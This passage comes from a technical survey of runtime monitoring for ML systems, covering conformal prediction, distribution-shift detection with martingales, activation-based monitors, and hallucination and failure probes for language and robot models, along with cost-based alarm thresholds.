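Asking for help made a large difference, and KnowNo needed fewer questions than the simpler method to reach the same share of correct plans. The two-point difference in completed sorting tasks means little because each method had only 50 trials. A robot that asks for help in 92% of trials is not very independent, though the researchers had deliberately hidden some of the person's preferences from it.

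In the kitchen, the plan was correct in 87% of cases, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text given to the language model describes the objects correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person answers faithfully, none of which is certain in a real kitchen.

GPT-3.5, an older language model and a weaker planner than Google's PaLM 2, favoured the last two options regardless of their content. When it replaced PaLM 2, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. A rise in requests for help could therefore be a useful sign of trouble, provided that the model becomes less confident as it gets worse.

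*LBAP* (2024) starts from KnowNo and adds an estimate of whether each action is feasible. This estimate is meant to bring the planner's confidence closer to the real chance of success and so avoid unnecessary questions.

### Boxes around runways

A vision-based landing system crops the camera image to a box around the detected runway, then finds the runway's corners to estimate the aircraft's position. A box that cuts off a corner can spoil the estimate, even if it overlaps the runway almost perfectly. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to enlarge the boxes so that they enclose the whole runway with a chosen frequency.

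Each side of the box has its own cut-off and its own score, which is how far the true runway extends beyond that side. The researchers chose a total error level of 30% and split it equally among the four sides, allowing each 7.5%. This is called a Bonferroni correction. The chance that at least one side falls short is at most the sum of the four sides' error levels, so the enlarged box should enclose the runway at least 70% of the time. The correction is cautious because one bad box often falls short on several sides at once. Measured coverage was higher than the target, between 73.9% and 77.1%.

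The boxes grew by an average of only 7 to 12 pixels per side, depending on the detector and the type of margin. Before this enlargement, the YOLOv5 detector scored 96.9% on average precision, a standard measure that penalises both missed objects and false boxes, but 0.8% when a detection counted only if the box enclosed the whole runway. Adding a fixed margin in pixels raised the stricter score to 56.9% and lowered the standard one to 92.7%.

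A 30% error level is far too high for landing an aircraft, and a stricter one needs more data. At 0.1%, each side of the box would be allowed an error level of 0.025%, and engineers would need at least 3,999 calibration images to get a finite margin. The test set, the only part of the data with real photographs, has 2,315 images. The guarantee also applies only to runways the detector finds, since a missed runway has no box to enlarge.

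The margins do not indicate when conditions are unfamiliar. One version adds the same number of pixels to every box, and the other adds a fixed proportion of the box's width and height. Neither changes with fog or glare, so a box on a badly degraded image gets the same margin as a box of the same size on a clear one.

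## Keeping and testing coverage when conditions change

Unfamiliar conditions break the exchangeability that conformal prediction relies on, so its coverage guarantee can fail just when an operator needs it. The cut-off q̂ was set from the old scores and does not adjust to new conditions. If 10% of true labels used to score above the cut-off and a fogged lens raises this share to 30%, coverage falls from 90% to 70%, and no step of the procedure detects the drop.

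Engineers can reweight the calibration examples to match the new conditions, adjust the error level as true answers arrive, or raise an alarm when the assumption fails.

### Measured losses of coverage

In *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022), prediction sets calibrated for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs contained the true label for 64% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Methods that produced smaller sets tended to lose more coverage.

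Milder changes can also push coverage below its target. *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports coverage below the 90% target on nearly all the alternative ImageNet test sets. With ResNet-50 and the score that gave the smallest prediction sets, coverage fell below the target for every type of image damage, even at the lightest level. With two larger networks and a more adaptive score, coverage usually stayed within a few percentage points of the target up to the third of five levels.

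A coverage figure means little without the size of the prediction sets, because larger sets can hide the effect of a shift. A shift often makes the model less confident, so more labels pass the cut-off and the sets grow. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) describes one score that kept its average coverage on shifted pictures by admitting many more labels, while another lost coverage and left a good number of classes below the target. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that a newer method, STPC, reaches the target on damaged and redrawn ImageNet pictures, but with very large sets.

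### Reweighting the calibration examples

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed that engineers can restore the guarantee after a covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. The weight depends on the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how common an input like x is in the new conditions divided by how common it was in the old ones. Each calibration example x_i gets the share

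p_i(x) = w(x_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new input's own share goes to an infinite score, because nobody knows its true score yet. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α.

Suppose a landing system has 100 calibration images, 90 from noon and 10 from late afternoon, and half of its new images come from late afternoon. The ratio of new share to calibration share is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for late afternoon and 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for noon, so each late-afternoon image counts as much as nine noon images. For a new late-afternoon image, the weights add up to 90 + 90 + 9 = 189. A 10% error level allows a weight of 18.9 above the cut-off. The new image uses 9 of that, which leaves 9.9, enough for one late-afternoon calibration image or nine noon ones.

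Reweighting reduces precision because a few examples carry much of the weight. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 36 for these 100 images. Some bounds on the coverage a team gets from its own calibration set are more conservative because they depend on the largest ratio anywhere. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 elsewhere, so these bounds are as loose as if the calibration set were about 21 times smaller.

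Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA aerofoils, resampling the test data to shift two of the five input variables. The target coverage was 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of the unshifted cases and 82.2% of the shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%.

Engineers rarely know the true ratio, but they can estimate it without any true answers by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from recent ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being recent, the ratio is proportional to p̂ / (1 − p̂). Estimated ratios gave 91.0% coverage on the aerofoil data. The test was favourable because the data had only five variables and one of the two classifiers could represent the shift exactly. The other classifier gave some inputs a p̂ of exactly 1,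 and therefore an infinite weight, until the researchers capped its probabilities.

The ratio cannot be estimated usefully in several situations that matter for safety:

- The calibration set contains nothing like the new input. A network calibrated without dogs has no examples to reweight when a dog crosses the road.
- The inputs have very many dimensions, as camera images do. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using a simpler variable if the whole shift comes from it. Time of day could serve for the landing system if images from any given hour still look the same.
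- The change has only just begun, so there are too few recent inputs to train the classifier.

Even a perfect ratio of input distributions does not help if the relation between input and answer has changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues apply similar weights to label shift, using the ratio of label distributions, but this too assumes that the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same.

### Correcting the error level after each answer

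Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no attempt to describe the shift. After each case, their method checks whether the set contained the true answer and adjusts the error level for the next one:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target error level, α_t is the level for case t, and γ is the step size. The term err_t is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, a missed answer lowers the level by 0.045, which makes the next sets larger. A covered answer raises the level by 0.005. These changes cancel out when the sets miss one answer in ten.

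For any sequence of T cases, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

With a starting level of 0.10 and a step of 0.05, this bound is 19/T. After 1,000 cases, the miss rate must lie within 1.9 percentage points of 10%. After 100 cases the margin is 19 points, so the bound guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 29%.

The proof requires no assumptions about the data. If the level falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so the next case cannot be a miss and the level rises. If the level exceeds 1, the set is empty, so the next case must be a miss and the level falls. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits how far the number of misses can differ from its target.

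The long-run miss rate does not guarantee anything about the next case. A useless rule that listed every answer nine times and then none the tenth time would also miss 10% in the long run. Suppose the landing system flies into fog at a level of 0.10 and misses three times in a row. The method corrects the level only after the misses, lowering it to −0.035, and at least the next seven sets are unusable because they contain every answer.

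With a larger step, the method adapts faster, but the set size varies more. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of share prices. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, intervals with a fixed error level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adjusted intervals kept coverage near 90%. Gibbs and Candès plotted four shares for which the fixed level clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12 they examined. Later methods in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) kept coverage closest to 90% within windows of 100 images, under both sudden and gradual image damage.

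Share prices suit this method because the true answer is available the next day. A hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a landing system does not receive the true position of the runway box during the approach.

### A bet against "nothing has changed"

A monitor can also test whether exchangeability still holds. For each new case, it computes a conformal p-value, the share of scores at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. The score can use the input alone, for example by measuring its distance to the training features, or it can also use the true answer. If nothing has changed, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

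At 20 frames per second, an alarm for each p-value below 0.01 would be a nuisance because it would sound every five seconds on average in ordinary conditions. A run of small p-values is much stronger evidence of a change than a single one, and a betting process measures the strength of that evidence.

The process starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each case, multiplies it by a betting function h(p), which averages 1 over p-values from 0 to 1. One such function is h(p) = 1 / (2√p). A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 125.

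If nothing has changed, the expected wealth after the next bet equals the present wealth. A process with this property is called a martingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often it can grow large:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Starting from 1, the wealth therefore has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, however long the monitor runs. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at 100 would finish with more than the initial stake on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

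### Rain in a driving simulator

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested such alarms on a simulated emergency braking system. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and was trained on images with a rain setting between 0 and 20. The rain changed only the images, not the tyres' grip. In one run with heavier rain, the network's error reached almost 11 metres and the braking car hit the stopped one.

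The researchers ran 200 simulations, and the rain exceeded 20 in 92 of them. They tried two detectors with six settings each. Every setting detected all 92, and none raised more than two false alarms in the other 108. The average delay ranged from 12 to 21 frames. One setting with no false alarms averaged 13.3 frames, or about two thirds of a second, in which a car at 90 km/h travels about 17 metres.

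These results are good but weaker than they look. Even with no false alarms in 108 runs, the true rate could be almost 3%, and the researchers searched for suitable thresholds, apparently on the same runs. One detector took 75 milliseconds per frame at its slowest setting, but a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. Ville's inequality doesn't apply to the other detector, because successive video frames resemble each other. Cai and Koutsoukos note that the martingale would keep growing even in familiar conditions, so they restricted it to a short window of recent frames.

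In another test, researchers painted lines on the simulated road to mislead a self-driving network. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

### Separating harmless changes from harmful ones

Ville's inequality limits false alarms when nothing has changed, but not alarms about harmless changes. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. If a hospital starts to treat more young adults, whose risk is easier to predict, an ordinary martingale may raise an alarm even though the predictions are as good as before.

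WATCH runs two martingales. The first uses only the inputs, and when it grows, WATCH starts estimating likelihood ratios to reweight the calibration examples. The second uses the true answers and computes its p-values with those weights, so it should grow only if reweighting cannot account for the change. If both grow, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large to correct. If only the second grows, the relation between input and answer has probably changed.

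In a test on medical survey data, coverage rose after a harmless shift. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH narrowed its intervals and raised none. With brightened images, WATCH raised an alarm when the damage was severe, but not when it was mild or moderate.

The table shows how many cases each method took to raise an alarm after a harmful change in the relation between input and answer, averaged over 200 runs. The researchers set a limit of 1% on each method's chance of ever raising a false alarm; this is not a measured rate.

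| Data | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Test on the rate of missed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Reweighting thus added almost no delay, and both martingales were more than three times faster than the direct test. Still, the sepsis model would process more than 100 patients before an alarm. The WATCH delays fell to between 102 and 156 cases under a weaker guarantee, which requires only that the first false alarm come after at least 20,000 cases on average. A camera at 20 frames per second produces 20,000 cases in less than 17 minutes.

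In deriving the 1% limit, early versions of the paper omitted an assumption about how new cases may depend on the order of past ones. Prinster and colleagues later published a counterexample in which a gambler gains 8.3% on average from certain bets although nothing has changed. The corrected theorem covers the covariate shifts they study. But their software uses a shortcut to compute the weights, and the theorem applies directly only to the first case after reweighting begins. The limit is therefore unproven for much of the period when WATCH is adapting.

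### Changes that come after a long quiet period

Many martingales add each new case to the reference scores. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that after a change, the new cases enter the comparison sample and make later ones look ordinary. The effect is worst when the change comes early, while the sample is small. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but its random quirks affect every p-value, so the simple argument that the bet is fair no longer holds.

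*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on an earlier method that deducts a small amount from every bet to allow for this error. With 1,000 reference examples and 99% confidence, the deduction is equivalent to a shift of about 0.05 in the p-value. The bets gain steadily only if the average p-value moves further than that from 0.5, so a change that leaves the average near 0.5 could go unnoticed.

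The wealth also shrinks while conditions stay ordinary, typically by about 18% per case with the bet 1 / (2√p). After 100 ordinary cases, it would take about 15 p-values of 0.01 to raise the wealth to 100, instead of three at the start. The earlier method's median delay grew roughly ninefold when the change came after 4,000 ordinary cases.

The remedy is to divide the initial wealth among many gamblers who start betting at different times. A gambler who starts just after the change has lost no wealth on the earlier cases. On synthetic data and corrupted ImageNet images, this method detected changes two to five times faster than earlier martingales when the change followed 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary cases. Liu, Prinster and Orabona also prove that, for any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms, the detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change.

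None of these limits guarantees that a monitor will detect a given change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies martingales to classifiers built on language models. At one setting, the monitor detected every shift for encoders, which read text without generating it, but only 57–77% of shifts for decoders, which generate text. The false-alarm rates there are measurements, and the study calibrated its alarms on 50 streams without a shift, which is only enough to measure the rate in steps of two percentage points.

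### Guarantees and the information they require

The table assumes a 10% error level for the sets and an alarm at a wealth of 100.

| Method | Guarantee | Condition | Needed at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction sets | At least 90% coverage on average | New cases are exchangeable with the calibration set | The input |
| Reweighted sets | At least 90% coverage on average | Only the mix of inputs has changed, and the likelihood ratio is correct | The input and a batch of recent inputs |
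| Adjusted error level | A long-run miss rate near 10% | None | The true answer soon after each case |
| Martingale on inputs | At most a 1% chance of ever raising an alarm without a change | Cases are exchangeable until the change | The input |
| Martingale on answers | The same, but it can also detect a changed relation between input and answer | The same | The true answer after each case |

A landing system cannot check its outputs against true answers in flight, so it can use only the methods that need inputs alone. Its successive frames are too alike to count as exchangeable. Engineers could instead take one frame from each approach, under comparable conditions, and run the martingale across landings. The 1% limit would then be credible, but the alarm would come after several landings at the earliest. The test could detect a lens that is slowly clouding over, but it would not warn a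 pilot about fog on the current approach.

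## Reading the model's internal states

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. For a given input, each neuron produces a number called its activation. Many networks use a rule called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so a neuron with a zero activation counts as off. A list of one layer's activations is the kind of feature vector that Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores compare with training data.

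Activations can reveal problems that don't show in the output, because different activations can produce the same output. Suppose a network computes its score for "car" by adding two activations. The pairs (1.3, 0.8) and (1.0, 1.1) both give 2.1. But if the second neuron never exceeded 0.8 on cars the network classified correctly, the pair (1.0, 1.1) is unusual. One kind of monitor records which activations occurred on correctly handled inputs and flags any others. Another learns from examples of success and failure.

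### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron is on or off. They run the trained network on its training images again and, for each class, store the on-off patterns that correctly classified images produce in a layer near the output. In use, the monitor flags an input if its pattern is not among those stored for the class the network predicts.

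Requiring an exact match is too strict, because many ordinary images produce a slightly new pattern. The monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. If the stored pattern is 001 and one neuron may differ, it also accepts 101, 011 and 000. The table gives results for a network that classifies handwritten digits and gets 1.19% of them wrong. The last column is calculated from the others.

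| Neurons allowed to differ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

Even with the widest tolerance, about two thirds of the alarms were false, and the monitor missed most of the errors. Results looked better in a second test, on stop signs, but that test was too small to support firm conclusions. Allowing three neurons to differ reduced the share of flagged images from 32.9% to 4.6%, and more than half of the images still flagged were real errors. The published percentages match a set of only 240 images, in which the number of flagged errors fell from eight to six.

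Cheng and colleagues argue that such a monitor is easier to certify than a statistical one because a flagged pattern is certainly new. They are right, but a new pattern does not mean that the network's answer is wrong. With exact matching, the network had correctly classified nearly nine in ten of the flagged digits.

### Boxes around recorded values

On-off patterns discard the strength of each activation. For each class, *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) instead records the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and these ranges together form a box.

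Suppose the first neuron ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 on correctly classified cars, and the second from 0 to 0.8. A new image that the network labels "car" produces the activation (1.0, 1.1). The first value is within its range, but the second is above 0.8, so the monitor flags the image. An on-off monitor would accept it if both neurons had been on for at least one training car.

A single box can be too coarse. Suppose the training cars form two groups:

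- one with the first neuron between 0.2 and 0.5 and the second between 0.6 and 0.8
- one with the first neuron between 1.2 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.2

An activation of (0.8, 0.4) falls between the groups but inside the large box, so the monitor would not flag it even if the network's answer were wrong. Two small boxes, one around each group, would flag it, but they would also flag an ordinary car at (0.51, 0.7), just outside the first group's box. Stretching that box by 10% about its centre moves its upper limit from 0.5 to 0.515 and removes the false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues use both adjustments and find the groups with an automatic clustering method.

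As with the drone monitor's four image checks, false alarms add up across neurons. If each of 84 neurons had a 0.1% chance of leaving its range on a familiar image, independently of the others, the monitor would flag 8% of familiar images. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a version that tolerates a few neurons outside their ranges. If it tolerated two, it would flag less than 0.01% of familiar images under the same assumptions. Real neurons tend to vary together, so the actual improvement would probably be smaller.

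To test the boxes, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in four image collections, then showed them images from all the classes. The boxes detected many images of unknown classes, and detected more when they covered several layers at once. When the researchers expanded the boxes to include test images of the known classes, the false alarms disappeared and detection barely changed, so the false alarms came mainly from having too few examples. Engineers have the fewest examples of rare conditions, such as an unusual traffic sign, so a tight box is likely to raise false alarms in those conditions.

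The monitor checked its boxes in less than a millisecond per image on a laptop, even with several layers. On one set of test images, the boxes took two seconds and more precise shapes with diagonal edges took 121. Boxes on four layers still gave better results than those shapes. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes, chosen after a preliminary study of other shapes.

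Dario and colleagues adapted the method to their runway detector. They collected the final-layer values for each runway the network found in the training images, kept only the correct detections, divided them into groups and drew a box around each group.

### Training a probe on successes and failures

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict a property such as a coming error. A linear probe has the form

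p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train a probe, engineers run the model on many inputs, store the activations, and label each answer right or wrong. They then fit w and b so that p is high for the failures. In use, the probe needs one multiplication for each activation, usually a few thousand, while the model itself performs billions. Most of the expense is in the labels.

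A probe's score depends only on where an activation lies along one direction, the one that separated successes from failures in the probe's training data, so it does not measure how unusual the activation is. Suppose w is (2, −1) and b is −1. For the activation (0.8, 0.4), the sum is 0.2 and p is 0.55. The activation (1.8, 2.4) is far outside both ranges in the car example, but it gives the same sum and the same p. An unfamiliar condition raises the score only if it moves the activations in the direction the probe learned. However, a probe can catch a familiar kind of error that lies well inside the box.

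Probes can also be trained on labels other than whether an answer is correct. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) uses semantic entropy, which measures how much a language model's sampled answers differ in meaning. If eight of ten answers mean "Paris" and two mean "Lyon", the entropy is 0.50 nats. A linear probe learns to predict from the model's activations whether this entropy would be high, and one version does so before the model has written anything. The method needs repeated sampling only during training. Like other scores based on agreement, semantic entropy is low when a model repeats the same false answer, so the probe learns to give such cases a low score.

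### Invented names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations while a language model is still writing. They collected about 25,000 answers from five open models, and Claude 4 Sonnet used web search to label each name or date as supported or not. The probe takes activations from a late layer and scores every token. A name or phrase gets the highest score among its tokens, because only part of it may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

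The labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged names. These mistakes affect both the training and the test results.

The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. The middle column shows results for a linear probe alone. The last column adds adapters, small trainable additions to the model's weights, which improve detection but can change what the model writes. The output scores are perplexity (how improbable the chosen tokens were), token entropy and semantic entropy.

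| Test | Best of three output scores | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia questions | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The training data contained no medical or mathematics problems from these tests, so the probe evidently learned something broader than its labels described. The mathematics result is more surprising, because a wrong solution usually contains no invented name.

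With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, simple scores sometimes matched or beat the linear probe. Token entropy reached 0.938 on trivia, compared with the probe's 0.918, and semantic entropy reached 0.852 on mathematics, compared with the probe's 0.845. Token entropy requires no labels, so engineers should try it before labeling data to train a probe, at least for short answers.

In long text, even the best probes caught only about 70% of invented names while wrongly flagging 10% of real ones. The researchers also made the system stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Reducing false answers meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production. The method can also miss a sentence that falsely links two real people, because the sentence contains no invented name.

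### Recognised and unrecognised names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a more direct signal of unfamiliarity. They asked small language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

To find the signal, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They scored each direction by how much more often it was active on unknown names than on known ones. They then compared the directions by their lowest score across the four types of name and chose the one with the highest, so that it had to work for all four. The chosen direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the film "20 Angry Men", but not on the correct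 names. A matching direction marked known names. Both came from middle layers and behaved as expected on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

The researchers then changed these signals to see whether they affected the answers. Strengthening the "unknown" direction in Gemma 2 2B made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" direction made the model invent facts about a fictional player, Wilson Brown. Larger models showed similar but weaker effects.

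These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the signal, which a probe's accuracy alone can't establish. As a monitor, though, the signal indicates only whether the model can recall facts about a name, so it may not catch a model that gets a famous player's birthplace right but his birthday wrong. Ferrando and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to factual recall.

### Robots that are about to fail

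A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. *SAFE* (2025) presents a failure probe of the same name for such models. The probe, a network of one or two layers, reads the model's last layer at every step and outputs a failure score. It adds less than a millisecond per step, under 1% of the running time of the robot models timed in the paper, and usually trains in less than a minute.

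The researchers recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on a real robot arm for each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. They trained the probe on ten tasks and held out three, repeating this with five different splits. The table gives AUROC in percent for the simpler version of SAFE and two alternatives. One is a distance score, which compares activations with stored successes and failures. The other is token entropy, which was available in only two of the four simulated settings.

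| Score | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 86.8 | 64.2 | 81.4 | 78.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 80.4 | 60.3 | 80.9 | 69.6 |
| Highest token entropy | 59.2 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 58.0 |

SAFE did best in every column, but on the real robot its lead over the distance score on new tasks was smaller than the variation between splits. The fall from 86.8 to 64.2 is the larger result.

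Plots of the activations suggest a reason. In one simulated setting, failures from different tasks fell in the same region because the arm usually failed the same way, moving erratically and leaving the camera's view. On the real robot, where failures were more varied, the plots showed no such region. Transfer to a new task may therefore depend on whether the robot fails there in a way it has failed before.

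*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TuG, a probe trained only on the steps before a mistake. People marked the mistakes in 3,180 recorded attempts. SAFE instead treats every step of a failed attempt as a failure, including the steps after the robot has dropped the object. That may teach a probe what failed attempts look like, but an operator needs to know that an attempt is about to fail. On new tasks, VLA-TuG improved a measure of early detection by up to 30% over the best earlier probe. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, which could help the system choose a correction.

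Guarantees on error rates transferred less well to new tasks. SAFE sets its threshold by conformal prediction on successful attempts, which should keep false alarms below a chosen rate. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate exceeded that limit in three of five settings. VLA-TuG sets targets for both false alarms and early detection. On familiar tasks, it met both in every run where calibration found an acceptable threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of those runs, compared with 0–21% for the alternatives. An operator with a new task still can't assume that the stated rate applies.

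### New subjects and new models

Findings on how well probes transfer in language models differ, partly because studies change different things between training and testing. *TriLens* (2026) reports some of the best results. Its probe uses the entropy of the word probabilities that each layer would give if it were the last. Averaged over four question sets, its AUROC was 0.907 when training and test questions came from the same set and 0.848 when they came from different ones. SAPLMA, an older probe trained on raw activations, fell from 0.778 to 0.678. The TriLens probe may lose less because entropy has a similar meaning in any subject.

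*Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) also found moderate losses. Probes trained on trivia lost 5 to 16 percentage points on conversational questions and questions about particular entities, but still beat scores based on output probabilities by 20 to 30 points.

Other results are much worse. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), both the new method and a plain linear probe did poorly when trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) compared six subject areas in five models and found that largely different neurons accompany false answers in each area.

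Probes also may not transfer well between tasks that share a name. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one collection of texts and tested them on another. AUROC was 0.837–0.943 for question answering but only 0.643–0.704 for summaries, even though the training collection also included summaries.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) gives a geometric explanation. On average, false answers shift the activations in one main direction, which a linear probe can easily learn, but the direction differs between subjects and can differ even within the same model. A direction learned from paired examples reached an AUROC of 0.943 on such pairs but 0.477 on text the model had generated itself, which is no better than guessing. The direction for the generated text was almost at right angles to the learned one, so a probe trained on the pairs barely responds to it. Because the pattern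 is simple, a new probe needs few examples, but someone still has to recognise that the subject has changed and label the new examples.

Probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 of AUROC on short ones, while probes trained on short answers remained about 0.10 behind on long ones. This is inconvenient for engineers because short answers take much less work to label.

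The same researchers used one model's probe to check another model's text, and AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The text must also be run through the checking model, and the probe reads that model's activations, so it cannot detect trouble that exists only inside the model that wrote the text. Probes on larger models did better, and all probes did better on text written by smaller models. This suggests that the probe depends partly on which facts the checking model can recall.

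### Failures that nobody recorded

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) argues that collecting examples of robot failures is costly and sometimes dangerous, and that the examples may not include failures that occur in new conditions. It instead proposes making small changes to the model's weights and measuring how much the resulting actions differ, which requires no recorded failures.

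*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also works without failure data. It measures the Mahalanobis distance between the last layer's activations and those from the training data, and combines this with a check on whether successive plans agree. When a robot plans several actions ahead and then plans again, the two plans overlap, and a large difference between the overlapping steps can indicate trouble. The distance can reveal an unfamiliar state even when the plans agree.

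The distance check could also stop a robot that is carrying out a new instruction correctly. *SAFE* gives this risk as a reason to train on failures. Engineers who expect both new tasks and new kinds of failure could run a probe and a distance check together, but they would have to decide what the robot should do when only one raises an alarm.

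## Turning scores into an alarm

Someone must choose a threshold before a probe's output, a distance to the training data or a confidence value can trigger an alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in simulated control tasks, points out that a deployed detector works at a single threshold. A good ranking doesn't determine what that threshold should be.

### One threshold, two error rates

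Suppose a monitor's score follows a bell curve centred on 0 when the component works and on 2 when it fails, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

| Threshold | Working cases that raise a false alarm | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15.9% |

The ideal score is the likelihood ratio, which divides how common an input is among the cases to be caught by how common it is among the others. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933) to OOD detection to show that no other score catches more foreign inputs at the same false-alarm rate. The same is true for catching failures. Engineers can rarely compute this ratio, because nobody knows in advance what the failures will look like.

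They can still set the false-alarm rate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that this requires only familiar data, while trading false alarms against misses also requires OOD examples. For example, if the component handled 10,000 frames correctly, a threshold exceeded by only the 100 highest scores gives a false-alarm rate of about 1%. This rate doesn't measure how many failures the alarm will miss.

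### The price of each mistake

Let p be the probability that the component is failing. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

p ≥ C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this rule for classifiers in general. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A case with a 2% chance of failure should then trigger an alarm, even though 98 in 100 such alarms would be false.

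The threshold can vary from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that refuses a card payment gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was legitimate. Approving a payment earns the bank 2% of the amount if it is legitimate and loses the full amount if it is fraudulent. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud reaches 3.8%, but a $100 payment only once it reaches 15.5%. A landing monitor could likewise use a lower threshold wherever a wrong runway position would be more dangerous.

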